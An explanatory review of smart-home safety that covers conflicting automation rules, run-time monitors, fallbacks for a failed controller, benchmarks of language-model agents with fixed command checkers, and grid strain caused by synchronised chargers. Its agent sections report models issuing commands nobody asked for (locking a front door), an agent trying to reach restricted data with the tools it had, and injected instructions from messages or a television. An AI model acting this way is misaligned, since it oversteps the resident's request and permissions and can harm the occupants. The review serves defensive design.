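Of the 135 violations Nguyen and colleagues found that did not involve a device failure, 86 were unsafe physical states, 27 were contradictory commands and 22 were repeated commands, which are often harmless. In one of the worst cases, four apps together unlocked the main door at night while people slept. One was described as unlocking the door only at the user's request, but its code did so whenever the house changed mode.

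Some violations came from the way people set up the apps. Seven student volunteers produced 70 of the configurations, and these contained 97 of the 135 violations. Five of the seven misunderstood an app that controls either a heater or an air conditioner and connected it to both, so the app would have run both on a hot day. None of the apps checked whether a device had carried out its command.

The 66% in the third study is less alarming than it sounds. IFTTT keeps each user's set of rules private, so Wang and colleagues constructed plausible households. They couldn't see the conditions attached to the rules, and assumed that any action that might trigger another rule would do so. The most common problem was duplicated commands. The researchers also estimated that if people who publish rules used all of their own at once, about one in five of those with at least ten rules would have a problem,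 leaving out duplicates.

These studies looked for faults in software and did not observe harm in homes. A violation is a sequence of events that could happen, and sometimes the owner wants it. Celik and colleagues asked forum users about the flagged apps and received eight answers. One user liked an alarm that sounded when a sensor found no water, because it reminded him to water his trees at Christmas. Another said lights switching on and off in an empty house could make it look occupied.

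The smoke fault can hurt someone only if a house has both rules, a fire starts at night, and the locked door delays an escape or a rescue. As an invented example, suppose that one home in 1,000 has both rules and that one in 1,000 has a fire at night each year. Among a million homes, the door would lock during about one fire a year. A household would be very unlikely to discover the fault through experience, but a checker given the right property to check would find it almost immediately.

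The actual frequency is unknown. In *Home, SafeHome*, Ahsan, Yang and colleagues (2020) believe that faults from overlapping commands and failed devices are very common and under-reported, but they give no count. The app studies used samples from 2017 and 2018, so their percentages should not be applied to the apps people use today.

### Testing with simulated residents

Rules also have to work when residents open windows and change settings whenever they like. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) used language models to play residents in a simulated room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner and a window. The simulation took its outdoor temperature and humidity from weather records for 2018 to 2023.

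The language model received a description of the room every 30 minutes and chose what to switch on or off. A program checked ten requirements every minute, including that the heater and air conditioner never run together and that the window is closed when nobody is home.

The room violated four of the ten requirements when it had no resident, most often in cold weather. Adding a simulated resident made violations of all ten more likely. The most frequent violations involved temperature, humidity and the window when nobody was at home. They were more common in hot months, with another peak in January. Rules that work well in one season may therefore fail in another, and a checker that assumes mild weather could miss these failures.

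It is much less clear that the simulated residents behaved like people. The three models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, and the study did not compare their behaviour with that of real residents. The researchers gave the models sample answers to imitate, and one of these gives the room temperature as 16°C but lists it as 0°C in the heater's entry. Some violations probably came from similar mistakes. The larger of two related models broke the requirements more often. Li and colleagues attribute this to its more complex and nuanced behaviour, but ordinary errors could have produced the same result.

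A violation also doesn't always mean that the rules are at fault. A resident who turns off the heater on a cold day may prefer a cold room. The method is still useful for generating sequences that engineers wouldn't think of. If a simulated resident exposes a dangerous combination of rules, the combination needs fixing even if a real person would rarely trigger it. But the method can't estimate how often dangerous combinations occur, and with only one room it can't test how heat or smoke spreads through a house.

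### Blocking a command before it acts

A check before installation can become outdated when somebody adds a device or changes a rule. Run-time enforcement instead monitors the house while it operates. *IoTGuard* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) presents a system that monitors apps this way to protect users from unsafe device states. In the smoke example, a monitor could block the lock command before step 5 because there is smoke. It needs to examine only the current state and the next command, so the million possible combinations don't slow it down.

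Blocking a command helps only if doing nothing is safe. If an unlock command gets lost, the door stays locked and the monitor has nothing to block. A monitor that checks only the next command can also allow a heater to start even though the heat will cause a window to open 20 minutes later. Ding, Hu and Cheng (2021) designed a system called IoTSafe to include such physical interactions in its decisions.

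*Home, SafeHome*, a 2019 paper by Ahsan, Yang and colleagues on the SafeHome system, proposes safety checks at several points. A routine is a sequence of commands, such as those that run when the family leaves home. Software can check a routine when somebody writes it and again when it starts, which avoids beginning something it would have to undo. It must also check each command just before sending it, because the house may have changed in the meantime. If a device fails, the system gets a short time to restore safety. For example, it might have five seconds to respond if an extractor fan stops while the stove is on.

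### Treating a routine as a unit

Routines that are safe by themselves can go wrong if their commands overlap or a device fails halfway through. Ahsan and colleagues (2020) describe a routine that opens the garage at 11 pm on Mondays, sends a robotic rubbish bin out to the driveway and closes the garage again. If someone starts a "good night" routine at the same time, the garage may close while the bin is in the doorway.

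The researchers demonstrated the problem with real smart plugs. One routine switched all of them on, and another, started slightly later, switched them all off. Often some plugs ended up on and others off. This became more likely with more plugs or a shorter gap between the routines.

SafeHome runs on a hub in the house and treats each routine as a unit. Either all the required commands take effect, or SafeHome undoes the ones it has carried out and informs the user. The user can mark less important commands as "best-effort", so a broken light doesn't stop the door from locking when the family leaves.

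Before a routine starts, it reserves all the devices it will use. It can lend a device to another routine before its own first use or after its last. When every routine has finished, the house must be in a state that running them one after another could have produced.

Home routines can run under three main settings. The strictest runs one routine at a time, which could prevent a dishwasher and a dryer from overloading a weak electricity supply, but other routines may have to wait 40 minutes for the dishwasher to finish. The middle setting lets routines run together if they use different devices. The most relaxed setting also lets routines that share devices overlap, as long as the final state is right. Two people can then make breakfast with the same machines, one using the coffee maker while the other makes pancakes.

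Ahsan and colleagues simulated a busy morning in which four people started 29 routines on 31 devices within 25 minutes. The relaxed setting was about as fast as an ordinary controller, which sends commands as they arrive. The paper's headline slowdown of up to 23% comes from a simulated factory with 50 workers.

The relaxed setting has other drawbacks. One person's routine may temporarily change something that another person has just set. When a quarter of the devices failed in a simulation, SafeHome abandoned more routines under this setting than under the stricter ones, though it undid a smaller share of the commands in each. SafeHome also can't fully undo some actions, such as running a sprinkler, because the water has already been used.

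SafeHome's ordering would not fix the problem in the smoke example. If rule A runs completely and then rule B does too, the ordering is satisfied, but the door ends up locked. The 2020 paper leaves safety requirements to later work.

Treating rule A as a unit could even make things worse. If both commands are required and the lights fail after the door has unlocked, SafeHome would abandon the routine and lock the door again. If the lock failed instead, SafeHome would turn the lights back off during a fire. Undoing half-finished work makes sense for most household routines, but in an emergency a partial response is usually better than none. Both commands should therefore be best-effort, so that each takes effect even if the other fails. Rule A must also be able to interrupt other routines, since under the strictest setting it could otherwise have to wait for the dishwasher to finish.

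### When the controller or the cloud fails

Ahsan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Google Home, Alexa and SmartThings relied heavily on their companies' cloud services. If a home's automation rules and safety checks run in the cloud, they stop when the home loses its internet connection. Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 disrupted Alexa and Ring devices in many homes at once, although the devices had not broken.

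Local control, in which a hub in the house runs the rules, removes the dependence on the internet and a cloud service for any rule that doesn't need outside information. Smoke detectors, lights and locks can work together without a distant server. Suppose the hub is out of service for ten hours a year, the internet connection for 20 and the cloud service for five, at different times (the numbers are invented). Rules that need all three are unavailable for 35 hours a year, while local rules are unavailable for only ten, even though the hub is less reliable than the cloud service. A broken hub also affects only one house, whereas a cloud outage is a common-cause failure that can affect many houses at once.

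Local control can't help when the fault is in the device. In January 2016 a software fault drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left their owners without heating. A working hub could not have controlled a thermostat with no power. A separate frost thermostat, wired to start the heating when the house gets close to freezing, would have protected the pipes because it doesn't run the faulty software.

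Each device therefore needs a safe default for when it receives no instructions. A smoke alarm should sound by itself, and a light switch should work by hand. Heating should keep the house above a minimum temperature, and a garden sprinkler should stop after a fixed time.

A controller that restarts after an hour offline should discard old commands and check the state of each device before acting. Otherwise it might carry out rule B's lock command long after the lights came on.

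For some devices, no single default is always safe. Ahsan and colleagues consider a garage door that returns to a fixed position after a failure. If it opens, burglars may get in, and if it closes, it could shut somebody in or come down on a car. A door that stops where it is and can be moved by hand is probably safer than either, as long as it can't fall.

Locks present a similar choice, since they can fail open or fail shut when the power goes out. Failing open protects people inside from being trapped, but it lets a burglar get in by cutting the power, and an ordinary power cut would unlock every such door on the street. It is better for a front door to stay locked from the outside and open with an ordinary key. From the inside, a handle should always open it, without power, a code or a phone.

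A handle like this also makes the smoke fault much less dangerous. Residents can still get out after rule B has locked the door, though firefighters may lose time getting in. A household can have the handle fitted without knowing which of its rules conflict, and the handle will still work if the controller, the internet and the power all fail.

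## What changes when a language model runs the house?

A language-model agent works out what to do anew for each request, so a model checker cannot search its behaviour in advance as it can with a fixed set of rules. A household can still check each command before it reaches a device. In tests, mostly in simulated homes, agents handled simple commands well but did worse at setting up lasting automations and recovering from faults. They also sometimes added commands nobody had asked for. A separate check is therefore worthwhile, though it stops only the dangers its rules describe.

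### From a request to a command

Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, describe an agent called IoTGPT that controls devices through Samsung's SmartThings platform. If a resident asks it to "make the bedroom ready for sleep", it goes through five steps:

1. Request: the language model decides whether the resident wants an immediate action, a trigger-action rule or an answer to a question.
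2. Home state: IoTGPT fetches a list of the connected devices and what each can do.
3. Plan: the model splits the request into smaller tasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming the light.
4. Commands: the model turns each task into commands the platform accepts. It takes the values, say 20°C, from the resident's past choices or from cautious defaults.
5. Result: IoTGPT tries the commands on a virtual copy of the home and gives any error message back to the model, which corrects the commands. The resident can then review the plan before the commands go to the real devices.

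The virtual trial checks for technical errors, such as a command to set the air conditioner to a mode it doesn't have. It would pass a command to switch on a heater in an empty house, because the command is valid and the heater would turn on.

A household settles the plan and commands of a fixed rule in advance, so a model checker can examine them before the rule runs. When an agent acts directly, there is nothing to check until it proposes a command, and a small change in wording can produce a different command. But if the resident asks for something lasting, such as a light that comes on whenever the fridge opens, the agent writes a trigger-action rule. That rule runs without the model, and software can check it like any other rule.

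### How often agents get it right

Yu and colleagues tested IoTGPT on 97 tasks in a virtual home with 26 simulated devices, using four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. They turned off the resident's review, so the agent had to succeed unaided. With its best model, IoTGPT completed about 84% of the tasks on the first attempt. An older agent, Sasha, completed 49% with GPT-4o. IoTGPT did better on reworded versions of the same tasks, when it could reuse its earlier work, but that is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar requests.

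IoTGPT issued unnecessary commands in 8% to 22% of the tasks, depending on the model it used. Asked to save energy when nobody was home, it turned off the appliances and also locked the door. Many residents would welcome the locked door, but it would shut out a child coming home without a key. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost marks because they added more such steps than the less capable GPT-4o, so a more capable model will not necessarily follow the request more closely.

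*SMH-Bench* (2026), led by the appliance maker Midea, is a larger test, with 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. An agent passes a control task only if it puts the right devices into the right state and leaves the others alone. The 13 models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best score on single explicit commands was 95%, but no model got above 71% on scheduled or triggered automations. Residents are also least likely to notice mistakes in automations, because a wrong one may not run until days later.

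People also ask for things their home cannot do. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 older models on requests that included devices or functions missing from the simulated home. The models were supposed to return an error message for such a request, or for the invalid part of it. The table shows how often two OpenAI models got the whole request right. "With examples" means the model first saw four worked examples.

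| Type of request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | o3-mini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid command | 47% | 74% | 84% |
| One invalid command | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Several commands, all valid | 14% | 46% | 58% |
| Several commands, all invalid | 0% | 62% | 64% |
| Several commands, some invalid | 2% | 23% | 38% |

The 0% is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks, because it comes from only 97 requests and GPT-4o often recognised some of the invalid parts, though never all of them. *HomeBench* measures partial success with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the agent's commands that were correct and recall R is the share of the correct commands that it gave. If a request needs four commands and the agent gives five, three of them correct, then P is 0.6, R is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67.

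A model can have a high F1 and still fail many requests. For example, o3-mini had an F1 of 86% on the mixed requests but got only 38% of them entirely right. These requests contain about six operations each, and if each operation has an 86% chance of being right, all six will be right only about 40% of the time.

This matters when reading *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), which reports F1 but not complete success. The study tested six models on 250 of *HomeBench*'s mixed requests: GPT-5-mini, a Grok 4 model, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B. Grok did best, with an F1 of 90% after software tuned its instructions. By the same rough calculation, it would get about half of the six-part requests entirely right.

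They then tested the same models on 25 cases of failure in the home, including power cuts, cloud outages, conflicting sensor readings and threats to life. F1 scores ranged from 33% to 49%. The results hardly support the researchers' conclusion that agents which act, look at the result and then decide again handle such failures better than models that answer once. Grok's score rose from 47.0% to 48.6%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, and three of the six models scored lower when they also kept notes on their own mistakes.

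Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also connected agents to a running installation of Home Assistant, a popular open-source home controller. The agents wrote working automations and switched lights on and off. They controlled both dummy devices and real ones, such as a smart light, but the researchers left out anything critical. The trial shows that the connection works, but gives no evidence that an agent can safely run a boiler or a lock.

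### What goes wrong

Ambiguous requests leave the agent to guess what the resident wants, and when. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, an agent called SAGE treated requests for lasting automations as immediate commands. If someone said "when I watch TV, I want my house to be like a movie theater", the agent would dim the lights at once but do nothing when they watched TV the next evening. The agent can ask a question instead, but if it asks about every detail, it is no more convenient than using the switches.

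An agent may also act on wrong information about the home. The information can be out of date by the time the agent acts, particularly if it plans slowly. SAGE needed up to 151 seconds for one instruction, long enough for someone to open a window or come home. A sensor can also give wrong information from the start. A controller that treats a house as empty whenever the family's phones are away will overlook a grandmother who doesn't own one.

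Commands to devices that the model has invented are often harmless, because a controller can refuse a command to a radiator that doesn't exist. The danger is that the agent will operate a real device instead. *HomeBench* gave the models a full description of each home's devices, so these mistakes did not come from missing information.

An agent may also mistake words from a message, a web page or the television for the resident's instructions. *PromptShield Home* (2026) tests this problem with 19 scenarios acted out and recorded in a real home.

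Sometimes the resident's own request is dangerous. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5 as the controller of a simulated household robot on 250 hazardous tasks, such as putting a fork in the microwave and starting it. The robot caused an incident in 143 of them. The model refused or failed to complete the rest, but lack of skill will not remain a safeguard as models improve.

### A fixed checker between model and device

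The simplest defence is to limit what the agent can access. Home Assistant's standard interface for language models lets them use only the devices the household chooses to expose, and no administrative functions. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found this too limiting and gave their agents wider access through a temporary key that the user could revoke at any time, but they still blocked access to the operating system and network settings. When they asked an agent for information from the restricted area, it tried to get it with the tools it had, and failed because the software enforced the limit regardless of what the model did.

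Narrow permissions aren't enough, because the same command may be safe at one time and dangerous at another. A fixed checker, which is an ordinary program, deals with this by reading the state of the home for itself and applying written rules to each command the model proposes. It then passes the command on, blocks it or asks a person to confirm it. The model has no other route to the devices and cannot change the rules.

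In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) use the same division of labour to defend networks of connected devices. Language models propose security measures, but a conventional program makes the final choice from a catalogue of ten and rejects combinations that conflict. Misleading data can still influence what the models propose, but it cannot add a measure that isn't in the catalogue. If a household agent were restricted to a list of permitted commands, someone who misled it could likewise only make it choose from that list, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

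Fixed checks take almost no time. *AEROS* (2026) tested a rule-based checker for robots on 1,800 requests, and each check took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. The checker blocked every invalid request and allowed every valid one, but as the paper points out, this follows from how the rules define "valid". The test shows that the program applies its rules correctly but does not assess whether they are the right rules.

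A second language model could do the checking and might recognise dangers that no rule covers, but *Before the Tool Call* (2026) warns that such a model can make mistakes and that an attacker can manipulate it. The same paper reports that a fixed checker called PCAS raised compliance with set policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models. Checks need not make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that they raised the share of tasks completed in a test outside the home, because some of the blocked actions would have irreversibly spoiled the task.

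### "Make the house warm before I get back"

Suppose a resident sends this request at 4 pm (the house and its rules are invented). The house is at 15°C, nobody is home, and she usually returns at six. The agent proposes five commands, and the checker compares each with its rules:

| Proposed command | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the thermostat to 26°C | The agent may choose from 16 to 22°C | Blocked |
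| Turn on the fan heater in the bedroom | Portable heaters stay off when nobody is home | Blocked |
| Light the gas fire | Someone in the room must confirm | Blocked, because nobody is there |
| Turn on the hall radiator | The device must be on the home's list | Blocked, because the house has no such device |
| Unlock the front door at 5:55 | The resident must confirm at that moment | Held until she does |

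The checker gives the agent the reason for each refusal, and the agent now proposes setting the thermostat to 21°C. Another rule forbids heating while a window is open, and the last reading from the window sensor is three hours old. The checker requests a new reading, which shows that the window is closed, and sends the command to the thermostat. Warming at 3°C an hour, the house reaches 21°C at six. The checker also sets a time limit, so that the thermostat returns to 16°C at eight if nobody has come home. It then reads the thermostat's setting to confirm that the command took effect.

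The request worked out well mainly because somebody had written suitable rules. Li and colleagues used language models as simulated residents and required the room temperature to stay within a set range when people were at home or asleep. That rule would not apply to this house at 4 pm, because nobody is home. If it were the only rule about temperature, the agent could heat the house to 30°C with a dog inside.

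The rule about portable heaters can also fail for a more ordinary reason, a missing or outdated plug label. The fan heater has no network connection of its own and runs from a smart plug, so the checker may receive only the command "turn on plug 3". Unless somebody has recorded what is plugged in there, the checker will treat the heater like a lamp. A correct label can become wrong when a resident moves the heater to another room.

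The checker also cannot detect whether the agent has misunderstood the request. If the resident is away until Sunday, heating the house this afternoon breaks no rule but wastes four hours of gas. The agent could avoid this by asking when she will be back.

Some commands are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. A checker can guard against this if it keeps a record of earlier commands. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a payments assistant with a daily limit on transfers to any one person. A household checker could similarly limit a heater to three hours a day in total, however many times the agent switches it on. But the paper stresses that its guarantees hold relative to fixed conditions and are "not universal semantic safety". For example, three hours of heating could still be unsafe if a curtain is touching the heater, even when the checker enforces the limit correctly.

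### When to ask a person

Asking the resident to confirm a command makes most sense for locks, heat and gas, where a mistake can hurt someone or let a stranger in. Asking about every command works badly. Suppose an agent sends 40 commands a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous, which is one every 50 days. The resident would answer 2,000 questions for each dangerous command, and would probably be approving them unread within a week. If the agent asks only about locks, heat and gas, and this comes to two questions a day, the resident answers 100 questions for each dangerous command, provided all the dangerous commands involve locks, heat or gas.

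San Francisco's robotaxis stalled when they sent their remote staff more requests for confirmation than the staff could answer. In a house, the limit is one person's patience. When it runs out, the failure is harder to see because the person keeps answering the requests, but without thinking about them.

IoTGPT has the resident review the whole plan once. This reduces interruptions, but a resident skimming six commands may miss the risky one. It would be better for the checker to pass routine commands automatically and put the risky one in a separate question that states the relevant fact, such as "Nobody is home. Unlock the front door?" The checker should block some commands even if the resident confirms them. For example, if a gas fire must never burn in an empty house, the checker should block the command to light it even when the resident approves it from her office.

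### Learning rules from past mistakes

A checker stops only what its rules describe, so the rules need to improve as people discover gaps in them. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each rule combines simple conditions, such as "carrying liquid" or "near a danger zone". If the rules missed an unsafe run, the program looks for conditions that would have caught it, and if they stopped a safe run, it looks for an exception. It tries each change on the labelled runs and keeps the one that improves the rules most.

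In the household test, GPT-5.1-Codex controlled simulated robots in 100 runs, 52 of which were unsafe. The experts' rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of the unsafe runs. The learned rules missed three and stopped four safe runs. The program had probably learned from many of these unsafe runs, since 52 is the number in the entire set, though the paper presents this as a test on new data. In a separate test, the program learned from 70% of the tasks and was tested on the other 30%. There the learned rules caught 89% of the unsafe runs, and one alarm in five was false. This is still far better than the experts' rules, which caught 33% of the unsafe runs in the full set.

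*AIR* instead checks for harm after each action. If GPT-5 judges that something has gone wrong, it tries to repair the damage, abandons the task and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. In the simulated household it detected all 143 incidents, repaired 134 and wrote an effective rule for 138. It raised no false alarms in 50 safe tasks, some of them deliberately similar to the dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato rather than a fork.

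Xiao and colleagues got these impressive results using descriptions of what to look for that they had written by hand from the benchmark's own list of hazards. An incident nobody had anticipated would be a harder test. When GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, it detected 96% of the incidents. Some descriptions were too narrow, covering a metal fork in the microwave but no other metal object, and others were too vague to identify any particular danger.

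*AIR* also relies on the language model to interpret both the descriptions and the rules it writes, so it is not a fixed checker, and it is slow. Safe household tasks took 40 seconds on average with *AIR* and 27 without it. Checking after the action is good enough for a thermostat set too high, because an hour of excess heat does little harm and the agent can turn it down, but it is too late if an open door has already let in a burglar.

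Learning from experience also depends on accurate labels. Ma and colleagues suggest using the approvals and refusals that people give when an agent asks for confirmation. If a resident has been approving every request without reading it, the program will learn from her approvals that dangerous commands are safe and add exceptions for them. A household system could reasonably adopt new restrictions automatically if they can't block an alarm or an escape route, because a mistaken restriction usually causes only some inconvenience. A person should review every new exception for locks, heat or gas before it takes effect.

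## Why can household devices following the same signal strain the electricity grid?

Electricity networks can serve far more appliances than they could run at once, because households switch them on at different times. A shared price, clock or command makes appliances switch on together. Their combined demand may then overload a local transformer or disturb the whole grid, even if every charger and heat pump is doing what its owner wants. A checker inside one house, such as one that vets a language-model agent's commands, can't detect this problem because each of that house's commands is acceptable on its own.

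### Why grids depend on different habits

Suppose a million homes each have a 7 kW car charger that runs for two hours a day (the numbers are invented). If the chargers started at random times over 24 hours, about one in twelve would be on at any moment, and together they would draw 0.58 GW. With so many chargers, the total would rarely differ from that average by more than 1%. If they all started at midnight, they would draw 7 GW.

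Engineers call this variety "diversity", and network companies rely on it when they choose cables and transformers. A street with 40 of these chargers would almost never have more than ten on at once, so building for all 40 would waste money.

Real drivers mostly plug in when they get home, but they arrive at different times, need different amounts of electricity and often skip a day. The skipped days lower the peak considerably. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026), a review of earlier studies, cites a result in which the peak rose by 183 to 215% if every car charged on the same day, overloading between 108 and 178 of 284 transformers.

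A cheap rate, a factory-set timer or a load controller's command can make many appliances start at once. Only the load controller knows roughly how many appliances will respond. An electricity supplier may not know how many chargers are set to start when its cheap rate begins, and a charger manufacturer doesn't know how other manufacturers set their timers.

More British appliances will probably respond to electricity prices soon. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026) reports that more than 11.3 million smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement by mid-June 2026. Under this system, suppliers pay for what their customers use in each half-hour, which gives them a reason to offer tariffs that vary through the day. The first phase of a scheme to publish those tariffs in a standard format is due in February 2027.

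### What a sudden jump does

The British grid runs at a frequency of 50 Hz, which is tied to the speed of the large generators spinning in step with it. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes at first from the generators' own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The initial rate of fall, in Hz per second, is

f₀·ΔP/(2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the sudden shortfall in power and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines. The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of the speed, so losing 1% of the energy costs only about 0.5% of the speed.

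For example, on a grid with 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, a 1 GW shortfall uses up 1/120 of that energy, or 0.83%, in the first second. The frequency falls by half that percentage, which is about 0.2 Hz.

The table applies the formula to a million 7 kW chargers on the same grid. The last column assumes that no power station or battery responds.

| How the chargers start | Growth in demand | Time for the frequency to fall by 0.2 Hz |
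|---|---|---|
| All at once | 7 GW immediately | 0.14 seconds |
| Evenly over 600 seconds | About 12 MW a second | 13 seconds |
| Evenly over 1,800 seconds | About 4 MW a second | 22 seconds |

Power stations and batteries respond to these changes, many within seconds. They would have time to follow either gradual increase, but hardly any to react to the sudden one. The formula also applies when demand falls. If the chargers all stopped at the end of the cheap period, the surplus power would push the frequency up.

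These figures exaggerate the danger of an ordinary midnight start, because British suppliers offer cheap hours at different times and the grid operator can prepare for a jump that happens every night. An unexpected jump is more dangerous, especially when wind and solar farms supply much of the power. These farms usually connect to the grid through electronics rather than heavy rotating machines, so E is smaller and the frequency changes faster. An attacker who broke into the systems that control many appliances could cause such a jump deliberately.

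### The rebound after load control

Load control can cause a jump in demand when it ends. Suppose half a million heat pumps each draw 2 kW when running and, on a cold evening, run half the time. Together they draw about 0.5 GW. At six o'clock a load controller turns them all off for an hour, which cuts demand by about 0.5 GW.

By seven, every house is cooler than its thermostat setting. All the heat pumps start at once and draw 1 GW, twice as much as before the event. With the stored energy assumed above, a sudden increase of that size makes the frequency fall at 0.2 Hz per second. Demand then stays 0.5 GW above normal for about an hour, until the heat pumps have replaced the missing heat.

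Releasing the heat pumps gradually over 20 minutes makes their demand rise by 0.8 MW a second instead of all at once, but it still reaches 1 GW. To lower the peak too, the load controller has to limit the heat pumps while they catch up. If each averages 1.25 kW instead of 2 kW, demand is only 0.125 GW above normal, but the houses take four hours to recover. Somebody therefore has to choose between a higher peak and leaving the houses cool for longer. The rebound does little harm when other demand is low, so ending the event at 10 pm may be better than ending it at 7 pm, provided the houses can stay warm enough until then.

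An unplanned power cut has a similar effect. After two hours without electricity in winter, almost every heat pump in the area needs to run. If 10,000 of them drew 10 MW before the cut, they could draw 20 MW when the supply returns. Cars that were charging before the cut may resume at the same moment, and cars whose cheap-rate period began during the cut may start charging too. The network company can reconnect one district at a time, but each district may draw more power than it did before the cut.

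### Britain's charger rules

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (UK government, 2021) already require new private chargers in Britain to combine preset charging hours with a random delay, to avoid some of this strain on the grid.

The preset hours must avoid 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm on weekdays. A charger doesn't need preset hours if it comes with an agreement to adjust its demand for the grid and its settings comply with that agreement. The rule moves charging away from the busiest hours, but it allows a preset start at exactly 10 pm. If many manufacturers chose that time, their chargers would all become ready to charge at once.

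The random delay spreads out changes in charging demand. Whenever charging would start, or its power would rise or fall, the charger must wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. It must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable. Because the delay applies to reductions too, it also spreads out the drop in demand when a cheap period ends.

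The charger skips the delay in three cases:

- The owner or another user has overridden it.
- Something else has already applied an equivalent random delay.
- The charger is providing what the regulations call response services to the grid.

The owner can also override the preset hours and any adjustment of the charger's demand made to help the grid. The charger must block any override that might endanger somebody's health or safety.

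A charger must still be able to charge a car without a network connection, but this rule doesn't specify when charging should start. One model might follow its stored timetable, while another might start charging as soon as it detects the fault. If a cloud failure disconnected 100,000 chargers of the second kind, only the random delay would keep them from starting together.

The delay has weaknesses. The figure of 12 MW a second assumes that every delay up to ten minutes is equally likely, but the rule requires only a "random duration". Chargers that nearly always picked a delay of under a minute would produce a much steeper rise. The delays can also stop being random after a power cut. A cheap device often calculates its random numbers from a starting value, and if every charger of one model restarts with the same value, they will all pick the same delay. Restarting 20 of these chargers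 together would reveal this fault, which wouldn't show up in a test of one charger.

The biggest weakness so far is the override. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero found that some companies had interpreted the rule as letting users turn off the delay permanently, when it was meant to let them skip it for one charging session. If only 143,000 of the million chargers, about one in seven, started without a delay, they would add 1 GW of demand in a single step. A driver who sees an idle charger may reasonably think it is broken and look for a way to turn the delay off. Citizens Advice, a British consumer charity, argues that people need to be told how the delay and the override work if they are to trust smart appliances.

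### When the whole street is charging

A random delay of some minutes slows the rise in demand but hardly changes the peak, because cars charge for hours. This may be enough for the national grid, where power stations can follow a slow rise, but a transformer that is too small for the street's peak demand will still be overloaded.

On a hypothetical street, a transformer can supply 250 kW to 120 homes. At midnight the homes together use 60 kW, and 40 cars each start a two-hour charge at 7 kW. The cars add 280 kW, bringing the total to 340 kW. If the starts are spread evenly over ten minutes, the load passes 250 kW after about seven minutes and stays above it for 116 minutes. Spreading the starts over 30 minutes shortens the overload only to 109 minutes.

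A transformer can carry some overload for a while because it takes time to heat up. But frequent overheating ages its insulation, and a severe overload can trip the protection and cut off power to the whole street.

The cars don't need to charge at the same time. *New electric vehicle charging rate design* (2026) uses data from Electric Nation, a British trial in which a network company had 673 smart chargers installed in homes from 2017. Most of the cars left home between 7 and 8 am. If the 40 cars on the invented street spread their charging over the seven hours from midnight to 7 am, together they need an average of 80 kW. The street's total load is then 140 kW, well within the transformer's limit.

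### What field trials found

The best evidence that a cheap rate can make local peaks worse is a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues (2025), which *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) summarises. The trial involved 202 electric-car owners in Alberta, Canada, between July and December 2023. One group earned about 3.5 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 pm and 2 pm.

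The researchers grouped the cars, ten at a time, on imaginary transformers with capacities of 12 to 24 kW. At 7 kW per car, two cars charging together would exceed the smallest limit and four would exceed the largest. The reward raised the number of off-peak overloads by 133%, and total overloads more than doubled. The cheap period lasted 16 hours, which left plenty of time to stagger charging, but many drivers presumably set their cars to start when it began. Managed charging, the trial's other treatment, halved the overloads.

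The trial assigned its treatments at random, so it is good evidence that the reward caused the extra overloads. The size of the effect elsewhere is less certain, because real transformers also serve homes without electric cars and the overloads were calculated rather than observed.

The same review covers a field experiment by Brinkel and colleagues (2023), which used public chargers in five local networks in Utrecht, the Netherlands. The company that ran the chargers scheduled them using the next day's electricity prices plus a network fee, which had three levels depending on how heavily loaded the transformer was. It also capped the amount of charging at the lower fee levels so that the cars wouldn't create a new peak later. The transformers were congested 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% under uncontrolled charging, a 21% reduction. Over a full year, that would mean about 114 hours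 of congestion instead of 140.

The gain in Utrecht is small in hours but matters for the design of such schemes, because the scheduler took account of the local transformer. Scheduling based only on price can recreate the problem. Samende and colleagues (2025) used charging data from 96 British households whose cars were managed by an aggregator, and simulated local networks of 120 and 205 homes. Electricity was cheapest from 11.30 pm to 5.30 am. *The overlooked price feedback* lists this study among those in which price-led charging produced a new peak, even though the aggregator was coordinating the cars.

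A serious objection to many of the simulations is that they treat the wholesale price as fixed, however many devices respond to it. In a real market, if a million chargers are scheduled for the cheapest half-hour, their demand pushes up its price and some are rescheduled. *The overlooked price feedback* argues that simulations exaggerate the peaks from home batteries by leaving this out, and *Smart charging without rebound peaks* makes a similar case for electric cars.

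The objection is convincing where the price can react before the devices' schedules are fixed. It doesn't apply to a tariff that sets the same cheap rate from midnight every night, or to Alberta's fixed reward. A national price also can't react to an overload on one street, because the extra demand there is far too small to affect the market.

All three studies concern local equipment, and none measured a disturbance in a national grid's frequency. The case for preventing such a disturbance therefore rests on physics and the number of devices rather than on a record of past accidents.

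### Four ways to spread demand

The remedies work at different scales, and some need a connection at the very moment when it may fail.

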